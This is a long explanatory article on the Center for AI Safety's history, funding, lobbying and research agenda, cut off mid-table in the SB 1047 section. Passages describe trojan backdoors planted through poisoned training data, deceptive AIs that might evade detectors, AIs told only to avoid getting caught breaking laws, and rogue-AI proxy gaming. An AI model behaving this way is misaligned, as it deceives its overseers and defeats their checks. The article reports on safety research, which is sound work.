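# The Center for AI Safety's turn from academic field-building to national-security strategy

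## The Center for AI Safety and the course of its work

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS, pronounced "case") is a San Francisco nonprofit that works on what its staff call societal-scale risks from artificial intelligence (AI). These are harms that could affect a whole society and, at the extreme, cause human extinction. Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher, founded it in 2022 with Oliver Zhang. Besides doing its own research, CAIS at first mainly served academics. It taught courses, hosted philosophers who wanted to study AI risk, lent out computing power and ran competitions. Such work is usually called field-building, which means enlarging a research field through training, money, equipment and shared problems.

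From 2023 CAIS also addressed the public and legislators, beginning with a one-sentence warning about extinction that the heads of the largest AI companies signed. In March 2025 Hendrycks published a strategy for governments with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The strategy centres on mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a standoff in which states sabotage any rival's bid to dominate the world through AI. In June 2026 CAIS set up an institute in Washington to work with the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and Congress.

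### Staff and money

CAIS started small. Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety*, a profile that draws on the organisation's 2022 tax return, lists five employees, $6.66 million in revenue and $816,760 in spending. Most of the revenue probably came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with ties to effective altruism (a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good). Its grant notice, *Center for AI Safety* (2022), records a recommendation in November 2022 of $5,160,000 for general support. If CAIS booked the whole sum that year, the grant made up 77% of its revenue.

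Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety* (2023) lists a further grant of $1,433,000 in February 2023 for a philosophy fellowship, a workshop and competition prizes. The foundation also listed $4,025,729 of general support in April. Scharfenberg's *Dan Hendrycks wants to save us from an AI catastrophe*, a Boston Globe profile from the middle of that year, described Open Philanthropy as the organisation's primary funder. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety exit grant* (2023), dated October 2023, records the last award, $1,866,559, which was enough for about one year of operations. The four grants total roughly $12.5 million over twelve months.

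CAIS found other donors. For 2024 it had revenue of $10.2 million and a budget of $7.2 million, and no single funder gave half, according to Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, another digest of tax data. The two funders Impala names, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and the National Philanthropic Trust, both pass on money for individual donors, so their names don't identify the original donors. One known donor is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who gave $1 million in 2024 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Center for AI Safety*. Schmidt Sciences, Eric and Wendy Schmidt's philanthropy, supported a competition with $250,000 in prizes, so Eric Schmidt's money reached CAIS before he and Hendrycks published their strategy.

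The Center for AI Safety's *About us* page from late 2025 lists teams for research, the computing cluster, field-building projects and operations. In June 2026 Devin Kim took the new post of president, in charge of the research mission and organisational strategy. He came from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, where he had led work on tools for training its Grok models. Hendrycks remains executive director.

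### The charity, the lobbying arm and the Washington institute

CAIS has a sister organisation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund (CAIS Action Fund), because of American tax law. CAIS is a 501(c)(3) nonprofit, according to its *Privacy Policy* (2025). Donors to such a charity can deduct their gifts from taxable income, and in return the charity may lobby only to a limited extent and may not support candidates for office. The CAIS Action Fund is a 501(c)(4) organisation, which may lobby without that limit but cannot offer its donors the deduction.

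The Action Fund's 2024 tax return, reproduced in the filings database Siviq, lists 2023 as the year of formation. CAIS dates the launch to 2024, probably because the Fund did little before then. It spent $139,139 in 2023 and $2,394,762 in 2024. The 2024 spending included $501,237 for outside lobbyists and $476,914 for lawyers. The Fund had four employees that year. Varun Krovi was executive director, and Hendrycks worked about five hours a week as unpaid president. The Fund also co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety.

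The Center for AI Safety Action Fund has changed its stated purpose. In its 2024 return, the purpose was to promote federal and state policies "that reduce societal-scale risks from artificial intelligence", which is also how CAIS describes its own aim. By July 2026 the Fund described its purpose as promoting policies that "maintain U.S. leadership in AI" and protect against national-security threats. Its priorities were American chip manufacturing, compute security, preventing malicious use, and American leadership in global cooperation on safe AI. Hendrycks explained in Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* that compute security means making sure AI chips go to legitimate users for legitimate purposes.

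The newest body is the Frontier Security Institute, which CAIS presented alongside its new president in *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026). Its task is to explain advanced AI to the people who buy, govern and use it for national security. Its leader, Isaac Harris, served 23 years in the US Navy, commanded a destroyer and later advised the Secretary of Defense on China and technology security. CAIS described the institute both as a new organisation and as the "Frontier Security Institute at CAIS", but did not give its legal form.

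### Dan Hendrycks

Hendrycks grew up in an evangelical family in Missouri, studied mathematics and computer science at the University of Chicago and earned a doctorate in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. He told Scharfenberg that religion had left him alert to the idea "that something could go very south with humanity". He also said that 80,000 Hours, a careers programme of the effective altruism movement, had influenced his decision to work on AI safety, though he denied ever having been an effective altruist.

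Machine-learning researchers first knew Hendrycks for other work. He and Kevin Gimpel devised the GELU, a mathematical function that many language models use inside their artificial neurons. At Berkeley he was lead author of *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which introduced MMLU, a test of nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school mathematics to law and medicine. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model at the time, answered about 44% correctly, compared with 25% for random guessing. For several years AI companies quoted MMLU scores when they released models, so Hendrycks already had a reputation for measuring what AI can do when he began working on policy.

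Hendrycks became a safety adviser to xAI in July 2023, Peters and Roth reported in *Dan Hendrycks appointed to advise Musk's xAI* (2023). He took a salary of one dollar and no shares, according to SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025). He has also advised Scale AI.

### Concepts that recur

Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue the goals that its makers and users intend. Engineers train a modern system on examples and rewards rather than writing its behaviour line by line, so it can learn to score well in training while following some other aim. If a powerful system is misaligned, it may lead to loss of control, where humans can no longer correct or stop it. Humans could also lose control gradually, by handing over so many decisions to AI systems that they cannot take them back.

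Superintelligence means AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. One possible route to it is intelligence recursion, in which AI research becomes fully autonomous and each generation of AIs designs the next. If an engineer still chooses the experiments, the research is not fully autonomous, even if an AI writes most of the code. The worry is that each round might take less time than the one before, leaving people fewer chances to notice a mistake.

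Deterrence means preventing an act by threat. It works if the other side believes it would lose more than it would gain by acting, so the threat has to be feasible and credible. The standard case is mutual assured destruction (MAD), from which MAIM takes its name. In this nuclear standoff, each side keeps enough weapons safe from a surprise attack, for instance in submarines, to destroy the attacker afterwards, so neither can strike first and survive.

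A benchmark, such as MMLU, is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score and compare AI systems. A theory of change is an organisation's account of how its activities lead to the outcome it wants. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) summarised its own in its review of 2023, *AISN #28* (2023). CAIS argued that lowering risk requires both research and regulation, since neither is enough alone, and that both must come quickly because nobody knows how fast AI will progress.

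### Main undertakings, 2021 to 2026

Most of the dates below come from that review, its successor (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #45*, 2024), and the list of publications on the organisation's homepage (Center for AI Safety, *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*). The first entry predates CAIS.

| Date | Undertaking |
|---|---|
| September 2021 | Hendrycks and three co-authors publish *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a research agenda |
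| April 2022 | CAIS forms |
| February 2023 | CAIS opens a free computing cluster for safety researchers |
| 2023 | A dozen academic philosophers complete a seven-month fellowship |
| May 2023 | CAIS publishes the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk |
| 2023 | The CAIS Action Fund forms |
| 2024 | CAIS releases WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge |
| July 2024 | CAIS and the Action Fund hold a launch event in Washington |
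| 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047, which the Action Fund co-sponsored |
| December 2024 | The textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* appears |
| March 2025 | Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang publish *Superintelligence Strategy* |
| October 2025 | CAIS publishes *A Definition of AGI* and the Remote Labor Index |
| April 2026 | CAIS publishes *AI Wellbeing*, on functional pleasure and pain in AIs |
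| May 2026 | CAIS publishes *AI Deterrence by Betrayal* |
| June 2026 | Devin Kim becomes president; CAIS announces the Frontier Security Institute |
| September 2026 | CAIS releases CheatBench, a benchmark of cheating by AI agents |

### A change of beliefs, audience or emphasis

Over these years, a growing share of the Center's work was for governments. Several explanations are possible, and more than one may be true. Hendrycks and his colleagues may have changed their beliefs, for instance by coming to expect advanced AI sooner or by losing confidence in technical research. They may have believed the same things throughout and taken them to a new audience. Or they may have kept both their beliefs and their range of activities but shifted the emphasis among those activities.

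If CAIS changed its beliefs, its earlier and later statements should conflict, or it should have abandoned work that only the old beliefs justified. Short timelines for dangerous AI were not new in 2025. In mid-2023 Hendrycks told Scharfenberg that AI might plausibly be able to build a bioweapon or hack within a year, and that within two years it could have too much runaway power for anyone to pull it back. It is harder to tell whether CAIS's confidence in technical research changed. CAIS still does such research, but in 2024 its researchers argued that most safety benchmarks largely track general capability, which would mean that much supposed safety progress is just progress in general capability.

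A change of audience would show up as similar claims made in different words, in different places, by people with different careers. The Action Fund's new statement of purpose fits this pattern, and so does having a naval officer at the head of the Washington institute. When CAIS announced Josué Estrada as chief operating officer, it promised a renewed focus on growing "the community of people involved in the AI safety conversation", and listed policymakers, technologists and the general public. However, advocates choose words that suit whoever holds power, so their wording is weak evidence of their views. "U.S. leadership" may reflect the views of the officials they hope to persuade more than their own.

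Emphasis can be measured by the shares of money, staff time and output that go to each kind of work. The figures for 2024 suggest that CAIS did not drop its support for academics. CAIS reports that its computing cluster had supported 32 papers by November 2023 and supported another 77 in 2024, while its users grew from about 200 to about 350. In the same year, the Action Fund's spending rose seventeenfold, from almost nothing to about a quarter of the two organisations' combined spending. That share is approximate because it uses CAIS's budget in place of its actual spending and would double-count any money that passed between the two.

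Funding could also explain part of the shift, even if CAIS's views did not change. Open Philanthropy's exit came just before the Action Fund's first large year, and an organisation that has to find new donors may take up the work those donors want. The timing alone cannot show whether CAIS was looking for money or changing its strategy. That would take evidence from the donors or from CAIS's own planning.

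The Center for AI Safety has hardly changed how it describes itself. Cause IQ's 2022 profile listed its mission as advancing safety research, building the field of researchers and promoting safety standards. In November 2026 the center listed the same three aims on its homepage and called itself a "research and field-building nonprofit", whereas the June 2026 press release used the phrase "research and advocacy". The programmes on the homepage are still largely educational: the computing cluster, a course based on the textbook, an introductory course with the online platform Coursera, and fellowships. But the teaching now covers a wider range of subjects. The current AI and Society Fellowship lasts three months and deals with the social effects of advanced AI and the institutions and policies that could help societies respond.

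## Building a research field, 2021 to 2023

Hendrycks worked out the plan behind CAIS's early programmes before CAIS existed. Few machine learning researchers then worked on catastrophic risk, and he wanted to bring in many more by turning safety into problems they could measure, publish on and compete over. If they made progress without also speeding up AI in general, tested safety methods and a professional culture of using them would be in place before anyone built a dangerous system.

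Two papers contain most of this theory of change. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), whose co-authors worked at Google, OpenAI and Berkeley, listed research problems. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) explained how such research might lower existential risk ("x-risk"), the risk of permanently curtailing humanity's long-term potential. Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, a CAIS employee, also made the case to people already working on AI safety in a series of posts called *Pragmatic AI Safety*. A survey of the field, *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (Thomas and Eli, 2022), recommended the series as a fuller account of how CAIS hoped to have an effect.

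### Problems that researchers could measure

Hendrycks and colleagues divided the work into four areas.

| Area | Aim | Examples of proposed work |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Keep systems working in rare, extreme or hostile conditions | Tests that simulate rare events; defences against unforeseen attacks |
| Monitoring | Detect misuse, errors and unexpected abilities | Detectors for unusual inputs; scans for hidden functions |
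| Alignment | Have systems represent human values and pursue them safely | Models of wellbeing; defences against systems that exploit loopholes in their goals |
| Systemic safety | Reduce dangers in the setting where people use AI | Software that detects cyberattacks; forecasting tools for political leaders |

Hendrycks and Mazeika connected these areas to a formula from safety engineering, Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability. The managers of a chemical plant can use less dangerous chemicals (less hazard), build far from towns (less exposure) or give workers protective clothing (less vulnerability). In AI, alignment research lowers hazard, monitoring lowers exposure, and robustness lowers vulnerability. Systemic safety can lower all three. The formula helps sort problems, but nobody has numbers to put into it.

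Both papers argued for starting early. They cited a report for the US Department of Defense which found that engineers make about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety early in its development. The designers of the internet paid little attention to security, and decades of patches have not fully made up for it. Starting early also leaves more time to find mistakes that experts miss. Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem, a result about colouring maps, passed peer review and stood for years before anyone found the flaw.

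Benchmarks were central to the plan because newcomers could use them to choose what to work on and to check whether a new method was better than the last. Hendrycks and Mazeika defined a problem's tractability as how much progress extra resources would probably bring, and they thought a problem was more likely to be tractable if it had a benchmark and researchers were already improving on it. By this standard, a problem that nobody knows how to measure will look intractable and attract few people, even if safety depends on it.

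Hendrycks and Mazeika's running example was anomaly detection. An anomaly detector flags inputs or behaviour unlike anything in the system's training, so that a person can check them or the system can fall back on a cautious response. Researchers can test one today by showing it unfamiliar images and scoring how many it picks out. In the long run, Hendrycks and Mazeika hoped for a detector that would warn of a rogue AI well in advance. That was a long way off, as detectors for large images in 2021 still could not reliably tell that random noise was unusual if they had not seen such noise before.

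Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless expected technical work to produce results. They graded twelve problems by importance, neglect and tractability, and gave only two the lowest grade for tractability: helping people to clarify their values and preventing unintended consequences. They gave most problems the middle grade, which meant that they expected reliable and continual progress. They called the grades a rough sketch.

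### Avoiding faster progress in AI generally

An organisation that recruits thousands of researchers to AI safety could make things worse if their work also makes AI more powerful. Hendrycks and Mazeika called this side effect a capabilities externality. They compared two hypothetical successors to a model, both of which score higher than it on a safety test. The first is otherwise no more capable than the original, while the second is also more capable generally. Only the first is clearly safer, because general ability can help a system avoid mistakes and can also help it do damage.

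They therefore asked researchers to report both the gain on the safety problem and any gain on ordinary tests of ability. Their example used ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. More accurate models tended to be better at detecting anomalies too, but some methods improved detection without improving accuracy. So the kind of work they wanted was possible, at least for this problem.

The rule excluded some popular research, including training language models on users' preferences, which many people regarded as safety work. Hendrycks and Mazeika argued that users prefer smarter models, so this training can amount to making models smarter. They suggested modelling more lasting human values instead, such as knowledge and friendship. They had a similar worry about truthfulness, which depends partly on accuracy, and advised researchers to focus on honesty and on how well a model's stated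 confidence matches how often it is right.

Some researchers said they needed more capable models to study long-term dangers. Hendrycks and Mazeika replied that plenty of neglected problems could already be studied, and that the rest of the field would produce stronger models anyway. Others argued that the most responsible team should race to build powerful AI first. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubted that any team could count on keeping its lead, and thought the money might do more good in safety research. Another concern was that safety work would make people overconfident and lead companies to release models sooner. Hendrycks and Mazeika accepted this as a future danger, but pointed out that many companies did not yet have a safety team.

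To put the rule into practice, they wrote a fifteen-question form, the x-risk sheet, and filled it in for five existing papers. The questions covered how a researcher's work would reduce catastrophic risk, how it might speed up dangerous AI, and whether it would make a product less useful. They took a yes to the last question as evidence that companies would not adopt the method unless regulation required it.

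### From papers to practice

Developers weigh the cost of a safety feature against its benefit, so research that lowers the cost makes them more likely to include it. Hendrycks and colleagues thought ready-made solutions would also let regulators set standards that were higher, easier to act on and less intrusive.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also expected crises to matter, and quoted the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote that what people do in a crisis depends on "the ideas that are lying around". If an AI accident suddenly forced governments to act, officials would need methods that researchers had already simplified and tested. By then, anomaly detection might be reliable enough to write into regulation.

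They also gave weight to safety culture, the attitudes of the people who build a system. A company with good detectors can still have an accident if its managers ignore the alarms. Safety culture was a reason to work with mainstream researchers, whose habits would shape future systems, even on projects that did not prevent any particular disaster.

Hendrycks and Mazeika did not expect perfect safety. They measured reliability in "nines", where the number of nines is k = −log₁₀(1 − p) and p is the probability of success. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, and one that works 99.99% of the time has four. Each extra nine makes failure ten times less likely. If the chance of an existential catastrophe stayed at 1% a year, civilisation would last about 100 years on average. At 0.1%, it would last about 1,000. They concluded that small improvements remain valuable even when a system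 is already quite safe.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes the risk stays constant, which the paper calls a simplification. If AI systems grow more capable each year, the nines achieved one year may not hold the next. Researchers also cannot check the figure for a catastrophe that can happen only once, so they would have to infer it from smaller failures.

### The programmes

CAIS began carrying out this plan in 2022 with a small staff. Its tax data listed five employees, but Thomas and Eli estimated that it had seven to ten full-time people, possibly because they counted contractors. Its projects already included papers on existential risk, lists of open problems, safety benchmarks, a competition, a training programme called ML Safety Scholars and a fellowship for philosophers.

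The competition took place at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, and dealt with trojans, which are hidden behaviours that someone plants in a model, often by adding poisoned examples to its training data. A few hundred poisoned examples among three million can be enough. The model behaves normally until its input contains a secret trigger. Contestants could win prizes for detecting trojans and for making trojans that others could not detect, so attackers and defenders pushed each other to improve. The organisers chose the subject because an AI that deceives its makers might also behave well almost all the time and then suddenly change.

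CAIS wanted the philosophers in its fellowship to work on conceptual questions about alignment, such as what it means for a system to have a goal. When Scharfenberg visited in 2023, the fellows at the office included Cameron Kirk-Giannini, Nick Laskowski, Frank Hong, Mitchell Barrington and Elliott Thornley.

The computing cluster was for researchers who lacked the hardware to test their ideas. Experiments on large language models need many specialised chips, which few university departments can afford. The cluster also gave CAIS some influence over what academics studied, since it was free only for safety research. By the end of 2024 it had supported 109 papers.

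That total is evidence that researchers wanted the cluster and used it, but it doesn't measure how much safety research the cluster caused. Without it, some users would have found other hardware, and others might have worked on something less useful. CAIS could compare the later work of successful applicants with that of similar researchers it turned down, but its published count includes no such comparison. The number of people who finished the philosophy fellowship is an even weaker measure, because the fellowship was meant to interest philosophers in AI risk for longer than the seven months it lasted.

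In *Safetywashing* (2024), CAIS researchers Ren, Basart and colleagues wrote that AI safety "remains poorly defined and inconsistently measured", and that this left researchers unsure how to contribute. The 2021 list of problems was supposed to fix this. CAIS had helped to increase the number of people and papers in the field, but by its own account the field still lacked clear measures to guide them.

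### Did the benchmarks miss the hard part?

Thomas and Eli thought it was good to interest more machine-learning researchers in existential risk, but they were less sure about the competition. They argued that people who want to win a prize may find tricks that work on current models and would fail on a much more capable AI. In the trojan competition, for example, the organisers knew which models had a hidden behaviour because someone had planted it. A deceptive AI might develop such behaviour in training without anyone knowing, and might then learn to avoid the detectors.

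Hendrycks and Mazeika had an answer to part of this. They called trojans a small version of the larger problem, on which researchers could practise, and did not claim that solving the trojan problem would make advanced AI safe. Hendrycks and colleagues had also warned against focusing too much on one simplified problem. They thought safety would come from several imperfect layers. A method that catches some failures is useful if another catches some of the rest, and each new defence makes an attack harder.

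That answer works best if AI improves gradually. Researchers can then see a detector fail on a somewhat stronger model, improve the detector and try again. If AI became far more capable in a short time, all the layers might fail together before anyone could repair them. Thomas, who wrote most of the survey, thought there was about a 70% chance of a jump too fast for one kind of regular testing to help. He gave the same figure for an existential catastrophe from AI. Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote that people often thought such a catastrophe unlikely and that some estimates were in the single digits for the next century. These different expectations help explain why one side valued steady progress on measurable problems and the other looked for methods that would still work on a far more capable system.

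In a 2022 paper, Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote about a future that was "far away and uncertain". A year later, Hendrycks told Scharfenberg that AI might be beyond anyone's control within two years. Part of the difference may be that a research paper invites more caution than an interview. But a plan that depends on training students and slowly changing a profession's habits makes more sense if the future in question is far away than if AI might be beyond control within two years.

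### States and competition in the early papers

Hendrycks was already writing about rivalry between companies and states when CAIS was still an academic project. He and his colleagues warned that competition could push companies and regulators to cut corners, citing Boeing, which made unsafe design choices in the 737 MAX to keep up with its competitors. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. The researchers added that governments usually introduce strong safety rules only after a disaster, and might hold back on regulating AI for fear that another country would build better systems.

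They also took their classification of risks from the US Department of Defense, changing one category to suit machine learning. In an appendix they proposed a strategy with four parts, which were trained personnel (called "force management", another defence planning term), research, safety protocols, and partnerships among universities, industry and government. They recommended AI tools to help political leaders and military command centres forecast events, because misunderstandings during the Cold War had brought the world close to nuclear disaster.

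Hendrycks and Mazeika went further into international security. They argued that whichever nation had the most intelligent AI might gain a strategic advantage, so others would find it hard to hold back. Even if researchers solved alignment and the great powers agreed not to build destructive AI, a terrorist or other rogue actor could still use AI to cause great harm. Stealing a powerful system might take little more than copying a file. These are also the main worries behind the 2025 strategy.

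In 2023 Hendrycks wrote a paper of his own centred on competition. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Research* page lists it beside *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. He argued that a kind of natural selection would favour AIs with undesirable traits. According to Scharfenberg's account, companies would have to hand more and more decisions to AI to keep up with their rivals. A company that told its AI not to get caught breaking the law might then beat one that told its AI not to break it. On this argument, a safe design is not enough because competitors can win by choosing a less safe one.

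The early papers offered mostly technical remedies, such as better cyberdefence, better forecasts and AI systems that cooperate. Hendrycks and colleagues called policy work "integral to safe deployment" but concentrated on experiments because they expected most of their readers to be technical researchers. Hendrycks and Mazeika said that policy could reduce the danger of AI weapons but left it outside the scope of their paper. The lack of policy proposals therefore reflects the papers' intended readers more than the researchers' views on what would work. This supports the view that CAIS later took its existing concerns to a new audience.

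In 2022 Hendrycks and Mazeika treated conflict between great powers as a danger because it drives states to develop terrible weapons, and they wanted research that would make such conflict less likely. The 2025 strategy also aims to prevent disaster, but it relies on rival states threatening each other.

### What CAIS kept

CAIS still runs the cluster and offers two courses, one of them on Coursera. The other uses Hendrycks's textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, published by Taylor & Francis. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, recommended the book even to readers who disagree with some of its arguments, because it covers both the technical and the social side of the subject. His comment is a publisher's endorsement rather than a neutral review, but it reflects how the subject had widened since the 2021 list.

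ML Safety Scholars is not among the programmes on CAIS's current homepage, and the philosophy fellowship finished in 2023.

The newsletters changed earlier than the courses. Between July 2023 and April 2024, Hendrycks's Effective Altruism Forum account, Dan H, listed twenty posts from CAIS. Only one was an issue of the ML Safety Newsletter, which covered research on attacks against AI models and on honesty. Eighteen were issues of the AI Safety Newsletter, and fourteen of those had a law, a government initiative or another policy question in the title. CAIS was still publishing the AI Safety Newsletter in 2026, when issue 74 covered a papal encyclical, a mathematical problem that an AI had solved, and a proposal to deter reckless uses of AI.

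## From a one-sentence warning to a California bill, 2023 to 2024

On 30 May 2023 CAIS published the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence calling for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Within a year the CAIS Action Fund was co-sponsoring a California bill that would have put legal duties on some of the companies whose leaders had signed the statement.

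### The Statement on AI Risk

More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement when the New York Times reported its release (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*). They included the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* also named Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who share a Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science.

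CAIS had sought signatories well outside the field. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (2023) named the Harvard constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe, the former Estonian president Kersti Kaljulaid and the environmentalist Bill McKibben. McKibben said he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it would deal with this danger in time. The published list, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, also includes the philosophers Peter Singer and Peter Railton, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, but nobody from Meta signed.

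Two months earlier, Elon Musk and many others had signed a letter asking AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. People who shared the signers' worries could still refuse to sign if they opposed a pause. The CAIS statement made no specific demand. Hendrycks told Fortune that a longer text could obscure the core message, and told Roose that a long list of measures would have diluted it.

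The short preamble gave another reason. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), it said that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a succinct statement might "open up discussion". *Statement on AI Extinction*, a forum post announcing the release, said that CAIS hoped to move existential risk further into the Overton window, the range of opinions that people can express in public without seeming extreme. Hendrycks also told the Australian broadcaster ABC, in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are".

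The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war conveyed the scale of the risk, and it also put AI among the dangers that states manage. Governments watch for outbreaks, stockpile vaccines, inspect nuclear sites and negotiate treaties. A reader who thinks of AI risk as similar to nuclear war, rather than as an unsolved problem in machine learning, will look for help from presidents and defence ministries instead of researchers. Hendrycks encouraged this view when he likened the signatories to the atomic scientists who warned about their own inventions. He said that the world had cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and needed to make the same effort on AI.

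However, pandemics and nuclear war call for different remedies. A pandemic can begin without anyone intending it, and most countries gain from stopping it. Nuclear war requires a government to attack, and governments rely partly on deterrence to prevent it. The Statement did not specify which of the two AI would resemble.

The release coincided with a meeting of American and European officials on technology, and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, wrote that his government was looking at the matter "very carefully". Sceptics suspected the companies' motives. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the possibility of a marketing ploy, since calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful. Marketing may explain why some of the executives signed, but it does not explain the signatures of Hinton, who had just left Google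 so that he could speak freely, or of the philosophers and lawyers. Other critics thought talk of extinction drew attention away from present harms such as bias and misinformation. Hendrycks answered that these were urgent too and that societies can manage several risks at once.

### Four sources of catastrophe

A month after the Statement, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside gave the detail it had left out in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). They traced possible catastrophes to malicious use, AI races, organisational risks and rogue AIs, and matched each of these four sources to a kind of cause.

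Malicious use has an intentional cause. A terrorist might use AI to design a deadly pathogen, or a government might use it to entrench its own power. The AI can work as its makers intended and still cause a disaster, so better alignment would not help unless the system also refused such requests. Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed limiting access to the most dangerous systems, carefully targeted surveillance, and legal liability for developers.

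Competitive pressure, which Hendrycks also described in his own 2023 paper, drives companies and armies into an AI race even if all of them would prefer to go slower. The remedies are regulation that binds all the competitors and agreements between states.

Organisational risks come from accidents like those that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger and the Chernobyl reactor. A laboratory might leak a dangerous model or miss a warning sign because its managers wanted to meet a deadline. Engineering matters, but so do audits, information security and whether staff feel able to report a problem.

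Only rogue AIs have what the paper calls an internal cause. One mechanism is proxy gaming, in which a system pursues a measurable stand-in for the real goal. If engineers reward a system for keeping people on a website, for example, it may learn to show them addictive material. Another is goal drift, in which a system's aims change over time as it adapts to its surroundings. These are mainly engineering problems, like most of those in the 2021 research agenda. Institutions still affect the danger, since a company racing its competitors may release a system that its own researchers do not trust.

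By this classification, malicious use and AI races are mostly problems for institutions, organisational risks are a mixture, and rogue AIs are mostly a problem for engineers. Hendrycks and his co-authors pointed out that even the people who build AI systems do not understand their inner workings well, which is a reason for more technical research. But, as Hendrycks and Mazeika had argued in 2022, solving alignment would leave other routes to catastrophe open. Hendrycks and his co-authors did not say when the risks might become catastrophic, noting that estimates varied.

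### The Action Fund begins to lobby

The CAIS Action Fund formed in July 2023, according to Cause IQ, and registered to lobby in Washington that autumn. Politico's *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* reported that CAIS and the separate, similarly named Center for AI Policy each spent close to $100,000 on lobbying in the last three months of the year. If the Fund did the lobbying for CAIS, it made up roughly 70% of the Fund's spending in 2023, and most of it must have been staff time, because Siviq shows $106,636 in pay and benefits that year and only $32,503 in other expenses.

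The Fund's revenue then rose from $718,870 to $3,577,153 in 2024. Fees to outside lobbyists made up 21% of its spending that year, and its largest single expense was $765,098 for other outside services. It spent $164 on advertising. The tax return gives one total for lobbying fees, so it doesn't show how much was for lobbying in Sacramento and how much was for Washington. SB 1047 is the only bill listed on the return among the Fund's activities.

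The Fund had modest aims in Washington. It organised a letter in which more than 80 technology organisations asked Congress to fully fund the AI work of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement. It also pressed for $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute, a NIST body that tested advanced models. Its method was to teach legislators about the technology. Krovi said in ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* that this builds trust because the lobbyist isn't asking them to support or oppose a bill.

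Critics told Borderlon that groups like these, with money from technology billionaires, were raising barriers for smaller companies and distracting Congress from job losses and discrimination. Nathan Calvin, the Fund's senior policy counsel, replied that the risks were still neglected and that AI was developing fast enough to outpace the response. CAIS did not think the safety groups were winning. Its May 2024 newsletter, *Lobbying on AI Regulation*, repeated a claim by IBM's chief lobbyist that his side had outmanoeuvred the safety groups because they had fewer ties in the capital.

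### What SB 1047 required

California state senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, in February 2024. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund co-sponsored it with Encode Justice, a youth-led group, and Economic Security California Action. In California, a sponsor is an outside organisation that helps write a bill and campaigns for it.

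The final version covered a model if its developer used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train it and the computing cost more than $100 million. Outside estimates put GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. President Biden's executive order on AI used the same number of operations for its reporting rules. A company that modified someone else's covered model became responsible for the result only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million.

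The bill required developers to protect a covered model against theft, build in a way to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol before training it. Before releasing the model, they would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The bill defined this as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or harm on a similar scale from an AI acting with little human oversight. Developers could not have released a model if the risk was unreasonable. They would also have had to get a yearly outside audit from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours, and they could not have punished employees who reported dangers.

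Only the state could enforce these safety duties, and members of the public got no new right to sue. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the maximum was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The attorney general could also ask a court to order a developer to stop.

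The harms listed in the bill, starting with weapons of mass destruction, were similar to those the Statement had compared with AI risk. The bill took access controls, audits, incident reports and liability from *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* and the earlier research agenda. Engineers could already attempt most of what the bill would have required, but it would have made their companies accountable for whether they did.

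### Amendments and votes

The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024. According to InfluenceWatch, a conservative watchdog site, an early version would have created a new state regulator called the Frontier Model Division. In August, Wiener accepted several changes, many of which Anthropic had asked for.

| Subject | Earlier version | Final version |
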